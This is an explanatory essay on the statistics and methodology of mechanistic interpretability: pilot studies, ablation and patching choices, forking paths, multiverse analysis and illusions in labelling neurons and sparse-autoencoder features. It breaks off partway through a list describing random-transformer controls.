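# Mechanistic stories from a few examples: which interpretability findings held up, and when to trust a pilot

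## How a mechanistic story is built from a few examples

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings, called parameters, are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that designing the training does not give engineers control over what the network learns, or even knowledge of it.

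Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the numbers that a network computes between input and output, and try to explain a behaviour as a series of steps that identifiable parts carry out. Such an explanation is a mechanistic story. Most of these stories start in a pilot, which is a first, exploratory study, usually on few inputs and without a plan fixed in advance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard for understanding a network. Someone who understands a network should be able to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some practical goal such as better control. A story that fits only the inputs it was built from does not meet that standard.

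### The parts of a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the model then gives every possible next token a probability.

Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. For a given position, a head computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" from each position it can draw on. It converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, then adds up the "values" at those positions, each multiplied by its weight. The other component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the information at each position separately and often supplies facts. It expands the vector into a much longer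 list of units called neurons, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original size.

Both kinds of component add their output to a running total called the residual stream. If *h* is the total on entering a layer, then, leaving aside some rescaling:

*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*(next) = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

Each layer adds its components' outputs to a running total, so the final total equals the original token vectors plus every component's contribution. Researchers can therefore remove or replace one term and run the rest of the calculation.

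Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often work with features instead. A feature is a direction or unit in the network's activations (the numbers it computes on an input) that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as a direction that is strongly active in text about Texas. Two kinds of auxiliary network help find features. A sparse autoencoder represents activations using a few active features out of many, and a transcoder uses sparse features to approximate the output of the MLP layers.

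A circuit is a small set of components and connections that researchers credit with performing a task. One well-known circuit continues repeated sequences. When the input is A B C A B, an early attention head copies some information about each token to the next position. A later head uses that information to find C, the token that followed B the first time.

The next terms describe ways of testing a story. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average. If the model stops continuing repeated sequences once the later head's output is set to zero, that head mattered. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of taking activations from "the capital of Italy is", inserting them into a run on "the capital of France is", and checking whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. The test picks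 out components that carry the difference between the two prompts, but it does not detect those that carry what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Steering adds a vector or feature to the activations to push the output in a chosen direction. For instance, adding a "refusal" direction makes a model decline more requests.

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit, run alone, reproduces the full model's behaviour. If the full model favours the right answer by a margin of 10 and the circuit by a margin of 8, the circuit recovers 80 per cent of that margin. Barez and colleagues say that circuits usually account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour, and that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

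### From one prompt to a diagram

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is a good worked example of a pilot, partly because it discloses more than is usual. The team works at Anthropic and studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers first chose a behaviour to study, which was answering a question that seems to need two steps of reasoning. Papers rarely list the behaviours that researchers tried and dropped before settling on one. Sharkey and colleagues call the habit of studying tasks because they are easy to define and analyse "streetlight interpretability", and report that attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well. Lindsey and colleagues do report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

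The next choice was the prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Another city or wording might have involved different parts of the model. Patching studies also need a corrupted version of the prompt, and the corruption method can change the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared adding random noise to the token vectors with swapping in a comparable word. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 in the MLPs' importance for recalling facts, but the peak was hardly noticeable with swapped words. On a separate task, the two methods identified different sets of attention heads.

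To find the components that mattered, Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for the model's MLPs. From it they computed an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. They then pruned the graph, since the full version is too large to read, and any pruning needs a threshold. Ablation brings more decisions of this sort. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six of them:

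- how finely to divide the network
- which type of component to remove
- what value to put in its place
- at which token positions to act
- whether to destroy the signal or restore it
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

Six choices with two options each would already give 64 procedures, before counting the choice of how to measure the effect. Accuracy can miss a large effect that doesn't change the model's answer, while probability exaggerates effects close to the point where the answer changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) therefore recommends using several measures, at least one of them a continuous score such as the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and the wrong answer.

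The researchers then read the passages on which each remaining feature is active and named the feature. Papers often omit how many passages the researchers read, which collection of text they came from, and how far down the ranking the researchers went. The researchers also have to judge how broad the name should be. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph is active on text about law and government in Texas, so "Texas" is a fair label for its part in this prompt but a loose one elsewhere.

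After naming the features, the team grouped related ones and drew arrows between the groups. In the finished diagram, Dallas leads to Texas, and Texas together with "capital" leads to Austin. The underlying graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin that skip Texas. Lindsey and colleagues report this shortcut and call their diagrams subjective and heavily simplified, but a reader who sees only the diagram cannot tell which paths the researchers left out.

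Finally, the team intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and led the model to name other state capitals. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The team had fixed its labels and groupings before measuring these effects, so it could not adjust them to fit the results. It could still adjust other choices, including the strength of the intervention, and some replacements that were not US states needed a stronger one.

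Some of the apparent confirmation is also automatic. The technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer agree with the graph by construction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rightly put most weight on changes in the model's output.

In practice, researchers guess, test, discard and guess again. Sharkey and colleagues observe that papers seldom describe this loop because they present only the final account. Statisticians use the term "forking paths" for the many reasonable choices that could have gone differently if the data had looked different. These choices need not be dishonest. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper on flexibility in data analysis, restates the core argument that even a single test can give a misleading measure of significance if the data suggested which test to run. Reconstructing the choices afterwards may not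 help much. In a 2022 project by Breznau and colleagues that the paper cites, independent teams ran their own analyses and the organisers later coded the teams' decisions. The elements they identified explained 2.6 per cent of the variance, and 95.2 per cent remained unexplained.

### The dispute over case studies

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too heavily on intuition and often fails to check that its methods reflect real properties of the network and that the chosen examples represent the phenomenon. A striking picture can make researchers feel they understand a network even if the picture is inaccurate. When researchers inspect examples by eye, they can also cherry-pick them, deliberately or not, and find what they already expected.

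Their main example is the saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of an input that supposedly drove a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested these maps with a random-network control, which repeats an analysis on an untrained or scrambled network to see whether it still yields a story. They reset the parameters of trained networks and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced similar ones. The maps had looked convincing because edges look meaningful to people.

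Leavitt and Morcos also object to claims that something merely exists, and they show what they would prefer with a series of hypotheses about neurons that respond to one kind of thing. The claim that such neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to refute. The prediction that researchers will find some is refutable but weak, since some might turn up by chance. A better hypothesis predicts that ablating them will lower accuracy. The strongest predicts that the drop in accuracy will be proportional to how selective the neuron is and will occur only on inputs that contain its feature, and it contrasts this with a rival account in which the information is spread over many neurons. Intuition is still the source of hypotheses in this scheme.

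The objection is stronger for modern networks, which have so many neurons and connections that someone who searches for parts that seem to wire together sensibly will probably find some. If a paper shows only those parts, readers can't tell how many other candidates looked like nonsense. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues list carefully selected examples and missing baselines among the field's continuing problems.

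Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are a biased sample and that they did not formally register hypotheses in advance. They defend the cases as existence proofs, evidence that a specific mechanism operates in a certain context, and say they cannot guarantee more. They compare their tools to a microscope and their work to the descriptive stage of biology. They argue that in a young field, thinking of the right hypothesis is often harder than testing it, so a method that suggests unexpected hypotheses is valuable even before anyone has measured how general they are.

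Olah and Jermyn take this defence further in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, arguing that quantitative studies can mislead too, if they carefully measure a quantity that does not track the property of interest. In their own group, summary statistics made a technique for finding features look promising until someone inspected the features. They think a qualitative finding is trustworthy when it shows structure too intricate to be noise or an artefact of the instrument. For example, it did not matter how many dull specimens Robert Hooke left out of his book, because the cells he saw under a microscope had that kind of structure.

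That argument holds only if the structure comes from the network, as Olah and Jermyn themselves say. Their counterexample is again the saliency map, whose structure may come mostly from the input image. The two camps are closer here than their rhetoric suggests, and the practical question for any pilot is whether the researchers ruled out other sources for the pattern they saw. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which proposes a statistical framework for testing explanations, likewise exempts exploratory work because it is meant to generate hypotheses. The existence-proof defence is sound for a claim about one prompt, provided that an intervention backs the claim. It does not support the broader claim that readers tend to take away, that the model generally does such things this way.

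### Four parts of a claim

A mechanistic story usually combines several claims that can fail independently. Separating them lets readers see which ones held up in a later test.

| Part | Question | Dallas example |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Does the component matter to the behaviour? | Suppressing the Dallas features changes the answer |
| Role | What does the component do? | The Texas features stand for the state, and swapping in California gives "Sacramento" |
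| Scope | Where does this hold? | The evidence covers a few prompts of the same form |
| Uniqueness | Does no other account fit as well? | A direct path from Dallas to Austin operates alongside the two-step one |

By these criteria, the Dallas story has good support on cause and role, but its scope remains largely open. The team's own evidence shows that the two-step route is not the only one.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly separate correlation from causation, sensitivity on particular inputs from a general causal role, and the existence of a circuit from its uniqueness. A component's role needs its own category because an intervention can show that the component matters without showing what it does. For example, a steering vector may change how often a model refuses while mixing several concepts, and its effect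 does not establish that the model itself uses a "refusal" variable.

Each part of the story needs its own evidence. Ablation and patching provide evidence about cause, but the direction of patching matters. Restoring an activation in a corrupted run tests whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting it in a clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Claims about role need predictions of what specific changes will do. The natural check for scope is to test the story on held-out inputs that weren't used to form it. Claims of uniqueness require a search for rival accounts, which pilot studies seldom include. The wording of papers often blurs these differences. When Joshi and colleagues had language models code 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the method behind them allowed. They treat this as a finding about vocabulary, not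 about whether the results are reliable.

For each case below, readers can open both the original study and a later test of it that used more inputs, other models or additional controls. Researchers are more likely to retest stories that are prominent or that rest on small or openly available models, and pilots that nobody revisited are excluded, so the cases are not a random sample of the field. The proportion that held up therefore cannot be used to estimate how often pilots in general are right. The cases are more useful for comparing what the original researchers did with which parts of their claims lasted.

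## What a handful of examples can and cannot show

One prompt can show that a mechanism operates in that case, as the Dallas example does, and it can refute the claim that a model always works in a particular way. Claims about what a model usually does are harder to support, because the strength of the evidence depends on how the researchers found their examples as well as how many they have.

### Five out of five

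Suppose a researcher draws *n* prompts at random from a large collection and the story fits every one. If the story fits a proportion *p* of the whole collection, the chance of such a perfect run is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The lowest *p* that still gives the run a 5 per cent chance is the 95 per cent one-sided lower bound:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an explanation holds on five out of five prompts, the one-sided 95 per cent lower confidence bound on its success rate is 55 per cent, so it could still fail on four prompts in ten. The bound rises to 74 per cent for ten out of ten and 89 per cent for 25 out of 25, and reaching 95 per cent takes 59 successes in a row. One miss in ten lowers the bound from 74 to 61 per cent.

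Hand-picked examples do not justify even these modest figures, because the formula holds only for random draws. If a story fits one input in ten, someone who looks through 100 random inputs has a 98 per cent chance of finding at least five that fit, and can then report five out of five. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, lists this as a concern for interpretability, where many findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement.

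The draws also have to be independent. Researchers often take many measurements from each of a few prompts, and measurements from the same prompt tend to agree. If there are *n* measurements in total, *m* from each prompt, and ρ is the correlation between two measurements from the same prompt, then

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Five prompt pairs with 20 samples each give 100 measurements. If ρ is 0.5, these are equivalent to 100 / 10.5, or about 10, independent observations. Taking 1,000 samples from each pair would still give the equivalent of about 10, whereas 100 different pairs with one sample each would give 100. Prompts that share a template can form a cluster in the same way. For a claim about language models in general, a study of one model has a sample size of one, however many prompts it uses.

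### Searching until something fits

A researcher who wants to know which part of a network does a job usually examines many candidates and keeps the best. Suppose a unit unrelated to the researcher's story has a 0.3 chance of fitting it on any one example. The chance that it fits all five of five examples is 0.3⁵, or 0.0024, so in a search over 1,000 such units, about two will fit all five. The researcher can't tell those two from a unit that does the job by looking only at the five examples.

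Even a held-out test of five new examples can rule out nearly all false finds. Each false find has only a 0.0024 chance of fitting all five as well, so the expected number of survivors drops from about two to about 0.006.

A 2009 neuroscience study showed the risk of this kind of search. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain whose signals appeared to track the people's emotions. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on a language model with random parameters. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual significance threshold. A standard correction for multiple tests should remove these correlations, but the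 paper warns of harder cases, in which an effect is well above chance but no larger than in a random network.

Such corrections exist for features too. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses "knockoffs", synthetic copies that imitate the features' statistical behaviour but have no link of their own to the labels. A feature counts as a discovery only if it tracks the labels sufficiently better than its copy does. The paper reports 129 discoveries, with a target of at most 10 per cent false, or about 13. The method limits the share of discoveries that are due to chance, but it does not show that the model uses the features, since a feature can track a label without affecting the output.

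### Forking paths

In *The garden of forking paths*, the statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguish "fishing", where a researcher runs many tests and reports the best, from forking paths, where a researcher runs a single test but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently. They think forking paths are more common.

One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a 2013 psychology paper by Beall and Tracy, which reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. When criticized, Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test exactly that hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believe them. But a pattern in red alone or pink alone would have fit the theory equally well. Beall and Tracy also counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile, while another paper in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to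 25. Researchers who see only one dataset may not notice that they are making choices, because each step seems to follow from the theory.

An interpretability researcher can do the same. If ablating a head hurts answers about cities but not answers about people, the researcher can call it a geography head. If the results were reversed, the researcher could call it a biography head, and the paper would still report one ablation that fits the label.

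Take the 64 analyses that six yes/no choices allow. If each has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding by luck, and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁶⁴ = 96 per cent

Real analyses of the same data share prompts and a model, so a fluke in one tends to appear in similar analyses. This correlation lowers the chance that at least one of the 64 analyses gives a false success. The chance would be 5 per cent if all 64 always agreed, and 40 per cent if they were equivalent to ten independent analyses. How often a researcher actually chooses an analysis that gives a false success depends on how much the data influence the choice.

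Gelman and Loken add that multiplicity matters much less when real differences and samples are large and measurements are precise. Interpretability experiments sometimes meet these conditions. If removing one attention head lowers accuracy from 95 to 10 per cent on randomly drawn prompts, luck is not a plausible explanation.

### How often a positive result is true

The error rate of a test is not the chance that a positive result is wrong. That also depends on how many of the stories researchers test are true to begin with, and on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a true one:

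chance that a positive finding is true = (power × prior odds) / (power × prior odds + false-positive rate)

If 200 of 1,000 candidate stories are true, the prior odds are 1:4. With power of 0.8, 160 of the true stories test positive. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, 40 of the 800 false ones do too, so 80 per cent of the positive findings are true. If forking paths raise the false-positive rate to 40 per cent, 320 false stories test positive and only 33 per cent of the positive findings are true. Nobody knows the real prior odds for mechanistic stories. They are probably much worse than 1:4 for an arbitrary unit in a search over thousands, and better for a component that earlier work has linked to the behaviour.

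A pilot with a one-in-three chance of being right may still be worth following up. The follow-up could be one further test on new prompts, with the analysis settled beforehand, a 5 per cent false-positive rate and the same power. Success would raise the chance that the pilot was right to 89 per cent, and failure would lower it to about 10 per cent.

*The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization*, by Pu and Kay, describes an experiment in which Zgraggen and colleagues gave people synthetic datasets whose true patterns the experimenters knew, and let them explore without statistical checks. On average, about 74 per cent of the insights participants reported were false. Accuracy improved only when confirmatory tests on separate data followed the exploration. The participants were looking at charts rather than neural networks, so the percentage itself does not apply to interpretability research.

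Even a real effect is likely to look too large in a pilot that researchers choose to follow up. Suppose that removing a head lowers accuracy by 10 points, that a small pilot measures the drop with a standard error of 10 points, and that researchers pursue the head only if the measured drop exceeds 20 points. About 16 per cent of such pilots would pass, and their average measured drop would be about 25 points, two and a half times the true drop. Picking the top component from a ranking also inflates the estimate. GPT-2 small, an early language model that interpretability researchers often study, has 144 attention heads. If removing any one of them made no difference to accuracy, and each measurement had an independent standard error of 5 points, the largest of the 144 measured drops would still average about 13 points.

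A follow-up planned around the pilot's estimate can therefore seem much more likely to succeed than it is. In *The Statistical Crisis in Science*, Gelman and Loken (2014) describe a study in which Nosek, Spies and Motyl found that political extremists tended to see shades of grey as closer to black or white. Before publishing, the three researchers ran a replication with a large new sample and an analysis they had set in advance. Based on the first estimate, the replication had a 99 per cent chance of reaching statistical significance. Its *p*-value was 0.59, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed more than half the time.

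### One head, two ablations

In 2026, an independent researcher nearly published the wrong one of two possible conclusions. The researcher was studying Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features. The researcher made 2,000 test sequences in which a pair of tokens appears once and then starts to repeat, and picked the feature that responded most strongly to them compared with control sequences. The researcher then ablated the attention heads in the same layer one at a time to find which of them drove the feature.

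| Head | Change in the feature when the head's output is zero | Change when the head's output is its average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Zero-ablating head 3 reduced the feature much more than zero-ablating any other head, and the researcher had half drafted an account of a one-head circuit. But when the researcher used mean ablation instead, ablating head 3 did not reduce the feature at all.

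A head's output on a given input is its average output plus a deviation from that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Later layers were trained with the average present and may depend on it. A large effect from zero ablation can therefore mean that the head supplies information about the input, or only that later layers need its average output.

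Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from a misleading replacement "spoofing". To isolate deletion, they search for the constant replacement that damages the model's performance least. No constant carries information about the particular input, so any extra damage from another constant must be spoofing. On a task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name, the least damaging constant caused, for the median component, only 11 per cent as much damage as replacement with zero and 33 per cent as much as replacement with the mean. Spoofing therefore accounted for most of the measured damage in both cases, though the share was smaller with the mean.

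The Gemma result should not count as proof that head 3 is irrelevant. *How to use and interpret activation patching* calls mean ablation only "slightly more principled" than zero ablation, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out that mean ablation deletes what varies across the chosen inputs and keeps what they have in common. The researcher averaged over the test sequences themselves, all of which contained a repeat. If head 3 sends much the same "repeat" signal on each of them, part of that signal survives in the average. Other heads may also be able to do the same job. The experiment covered one layer of one model and did not try resampling, which replaces the head's output with its output on a different input. The result does show that zero ablation alone is not enough evidence to claim confidently that head 3 drives this feature.

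Choices of this kind don't always reverse a result. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small by their importance for recalling facts. The first MLP layer ranked first whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value from another prompt, though the size of the effect varied.

The choice of replacement values can matter more when researchers keep a circuit and replace everything else than when they remove the circuit. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tested both on a model with GPT-2 small's design. Removing the circuit changed between 74 and 81 per cent of predictions, depending on the replacement. Keeping only the circuit preserved 33 per cent of predictions when everything else was set to zero, 5 per cent with averages and 3 per cent with resampled values. According to Oskin, many components push against the predicted token, so zeroing them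 removes that opposition and makes the circuit look more capable than it is.

### Errors that more examples cure, and errors that they don't

Oskin's paper also contains a clear case of sampling error. He compared two ways of choosing which components to keep. One traced the inputs of important components backwards through the network, and the other simply took the same number of components with the largest direct contributions. On 28 predictions, tracing backwards preserved the model's answer 54 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for the simpler method. On 150 predictions, tracing backwards preserved it 60 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for the simpler method. The new five-point gap could also be noise, but on the original GPT-2 the simpler method preserved the answer more often, by 87 per cent to 65.

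The margin of error shows why the first comparison was unreliable. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent examples, the 95 per cent margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When *p* is near a half, the margin is about 19 percentage points either way for 28 examples and 8 points for 150. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. Estimates can also vary with the random seed or the sample of prompts, so *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns against trusting a single estimate of a circuit.

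The Gemma experiment had a different problem. It already used 2,000 sequences, and 20,000 would have made the 57 per cent more precise without showing whether it measured lost information or a misleading replacement. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists three ways in which an explanation can fail even with unlimited data:

- Every explanation of the permitted kind may fit the network poorly.
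- Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well.
- Researchers may measure something other than what they claim. They might show, for example, that a concept can be read from the activations and conclude that the network uses it.

These problems call for a better experiment rather than a larger sample. Researchers may need to consider a wider class of explanations, use an intervention for which the rival explanations predict different results, or add a control that isolates the quantity in the claim. A larger sample can do harm because its narrower margin of error makes the wrong inference look secure.

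### Running every reasonable analysis

When nobody can say which analytic option is right, researchers can run a multiverse analysis. They list the defensible options for each choice, run the combinations and report the full spread of results. Steegen and colleagues named the method in a 2016 paper, where they tried between 120 and 210 combinations. Some later analyses have tried billions, and AI agents now make such reruns easier.

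In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) applied the method to circuit discovery, using the same name-completion task in GPT-2 small. He varied seven choices, including the ablation method, the measure of success and the wording of the prompts, and took every option from published software. He registered his plan before the main run. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. The statements from two combinations picked at random disagreed 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

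Part of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, about 27 per cent of pairs still disagreed, against 42 per cent for random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore carry information, but two competent analysts could still reach different conclusions. Agreeing on one measure of success, the choice that most influenced the statement, reduced the overall disagreement only to 59 per cent.

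Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman warn in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that a conclusion is not probably true just because it appears in a high percentage of combinations. The combinations depend on one another, and some are better analyses than others. Researchers also have to choose which combinations to include. In 2019 Orben and Przybylski found only a small link between teenagers' use of digital technology and their well-being. Twenge and colleagues ran their own multiverse on the same datasets and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls.

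Rohrer and colleagues' most serious objection is that the combinations may not all address the same question. This applies to Mahale's study, whose measures include sufficiency (whether a circuit can produce the behaviour alone) and comprehensiveness (whether the behaviour breaks without it). Two circuits can differ on these measures without either being a mistake. The objection weakens the 73 per cent figure as an estimate of how unsettled the science is, but it does less to weaken Mahale's practical point that a reader of a single circuit paper cannot tell which of these statements another analyst would have reached. His result covers one model and one task. He has registered a repeat on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, along with the criteria for deciding whether the finding replicates.

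## Naming neurons and features by their strongest examples

The simplest mechanistic story gives a meaning to one unit of a network. Researchers often name the unit after what the passages that activate it most have in common. They build larger stories, such as the Dallas diagram, from these labels, so a wrong label can spoil an otherwise careful circuit.

### Neuron 221

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that turns sentences into vectors. In pilot experiments on one dataset, many neurons in the model's final layer seemed to have clear meanings. When the model read questions from the website Quora, for instance, the questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. When the same model read Wikipedia passages, the sentences that most activated this neuron opened with a date and described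 historical events. When it read sentences from novels, the top sentences described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the team used 624,712 sentences from four datasets: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 entries from Wikipedia at large, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. BERT's final layer represents each sentence with 768 numbers, and the team treated each number as a neuron. For randomly selected neurons, annotators read the ten sentences in a dataset with the highest activation and looked for a shared property. They did the same with the top ten sentences for random directions, which mix all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions, and with sets of ten random sentences. Two of the six annotators read each set. They knew which dataset the sentences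 came from, but not whether they were top examples or random ones.

| Sentences shown | Number | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators rarely disagreed about whether a neuron's sentences had a pattern, yet the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four datasets. Agreement between annotators is therefore weak evidence for a label, because two people can correctly spot what ten sentences share and both be wrong about what the neuron responds to in general.

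Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, although there is no particular reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept. With only 25 neurons, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, which is too wide to tell whether neurons or random directions produce patterns more often. The gap between either of them and random sentences is much too large to be due to chance.

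Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations for the illusion:

- Each dataset covers a narrow slice of English. A simple classifier could usually tell from a sentence's vector which dataset it came from, so the most extreme sentences in any direction come from a different region of the space in each dataset.
- BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along a direction are often neighbours, and neighbours tend to share a topic whether or not the direction means anything.
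- People see patterns too readily. The annotators ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 reported patterns per direction.

The most isolated 1 per cent of Quora sentences accounted for 48 per cent of all top activations in that dataset, but the illusion persisted when the team removed them.

The idea that directions carry meaning held up in part. The team sorted sentences into five groups by activation and looked for words whose frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. For 1.6 per cent of neuron–word pairs, the trend ran the same way in all four datasets. Given the rates within each dataset, we would expect only about 0.06 per cent if the datasets were independent. Common verbs and pronouns were among the words with the most such trends. Someone reading the top ten sentences would probably miss these trends, because every sentence involves several concepts.

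The labels therefore failed on scope, because they held only within a dataset, and on uniqueness, because random directions yielded equally convincing ones. The team did not intervene on any neuron, so the experiment did not test causation. It covered one model and mainly one layer, with an informal look at two others. The researchers caught the scope problem with little extra work, by trying a second dataset before they published the labels from the first.

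### From neurons to sparse features

One proposed reason why neurons lack single meanings is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with others. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to find those directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs mainly on activations from two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. For an activation vector *x*, the autoencoder computes

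*c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *M*ᵀ*c*

Each row of the matrix *M* is the direction of one feature, and each entry of *c* is that feature's activation. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector *x̂* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of *x*, and training adjusts *M* and *b* to make the following quantity small:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α‖*c*‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total activation of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. A larger α gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Neither term measures what a feature means or whether the language model uses it, so researchers have to establish both separately.

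Many later autoencoders use separate matrices to detect features (the encoder) and rebuild the activations (the decoder). Some replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the *k* strongest features. Later autoencoders can also have tens of thousands of features or more, too many for people to label by hand.

Bills and colleagues introduced an automated method for labeling features and scoring the labels in 2023. A language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a label. A language model then uses the label to predict the feature's activation on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Cunningham and colleagues show results for the first five features in one layer, rather than hand-picked ones. The label "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject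 or object" scored −0.11.

Cunningham and colleagues then compared 150 features from the autoencoder with 150 from each of several alternatives, including single neurons, random directions and two standard statistical methods. The autoencoder's features scored clearly higher on average in early layers. By layer 4 one of the statistical methods scored about as well, and in the final layer the autoencoder had almost no advantage. They suggest that later features may be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them.

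Predicting an activation for every token takes a lot of compute. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, developed scores that need less compute and treat a label as a classifier. In "detection", a language model uses the label to decide which passages activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. On 81 labels that people had also rated, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings, against 0.60 for the older method of predicting activations and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing thus agrees fairly well with human judgement of whether a label fits, but a label can fit even if the feature reflects nothing that the model under study learned.

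### A control from saliency maps

Researchers can check for this with a random-network control. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some saliency maps barely change when the network's parameters are randomized, and later tests of sparse autoencoders took the control from that paper.

Adebayo and colleagues ran two tests on image classifiers. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps at each stage. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images, so if its map looks the same as a properly trained network's, the map cannot explain how images relate to their labels.

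Plain gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would affect the output, passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible in its maps after much of the network was random, but the correlation between the signed maps (which distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it) fell to zero almost at once. This method roughly multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image shows through, and people judging the maps by eye would have missed the change.

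*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that whether a method fails the tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* depends on the images. Its experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from its maps for a random one. A failed control is therefore evidence about a method on a particular kind of input, and researchers need inputs on which a trained and a random network could produce visibly different results.

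### Similar scores from untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the control to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with four variants:

- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
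- the same, but with the trained token vectors left in place
- the model as it was before training began
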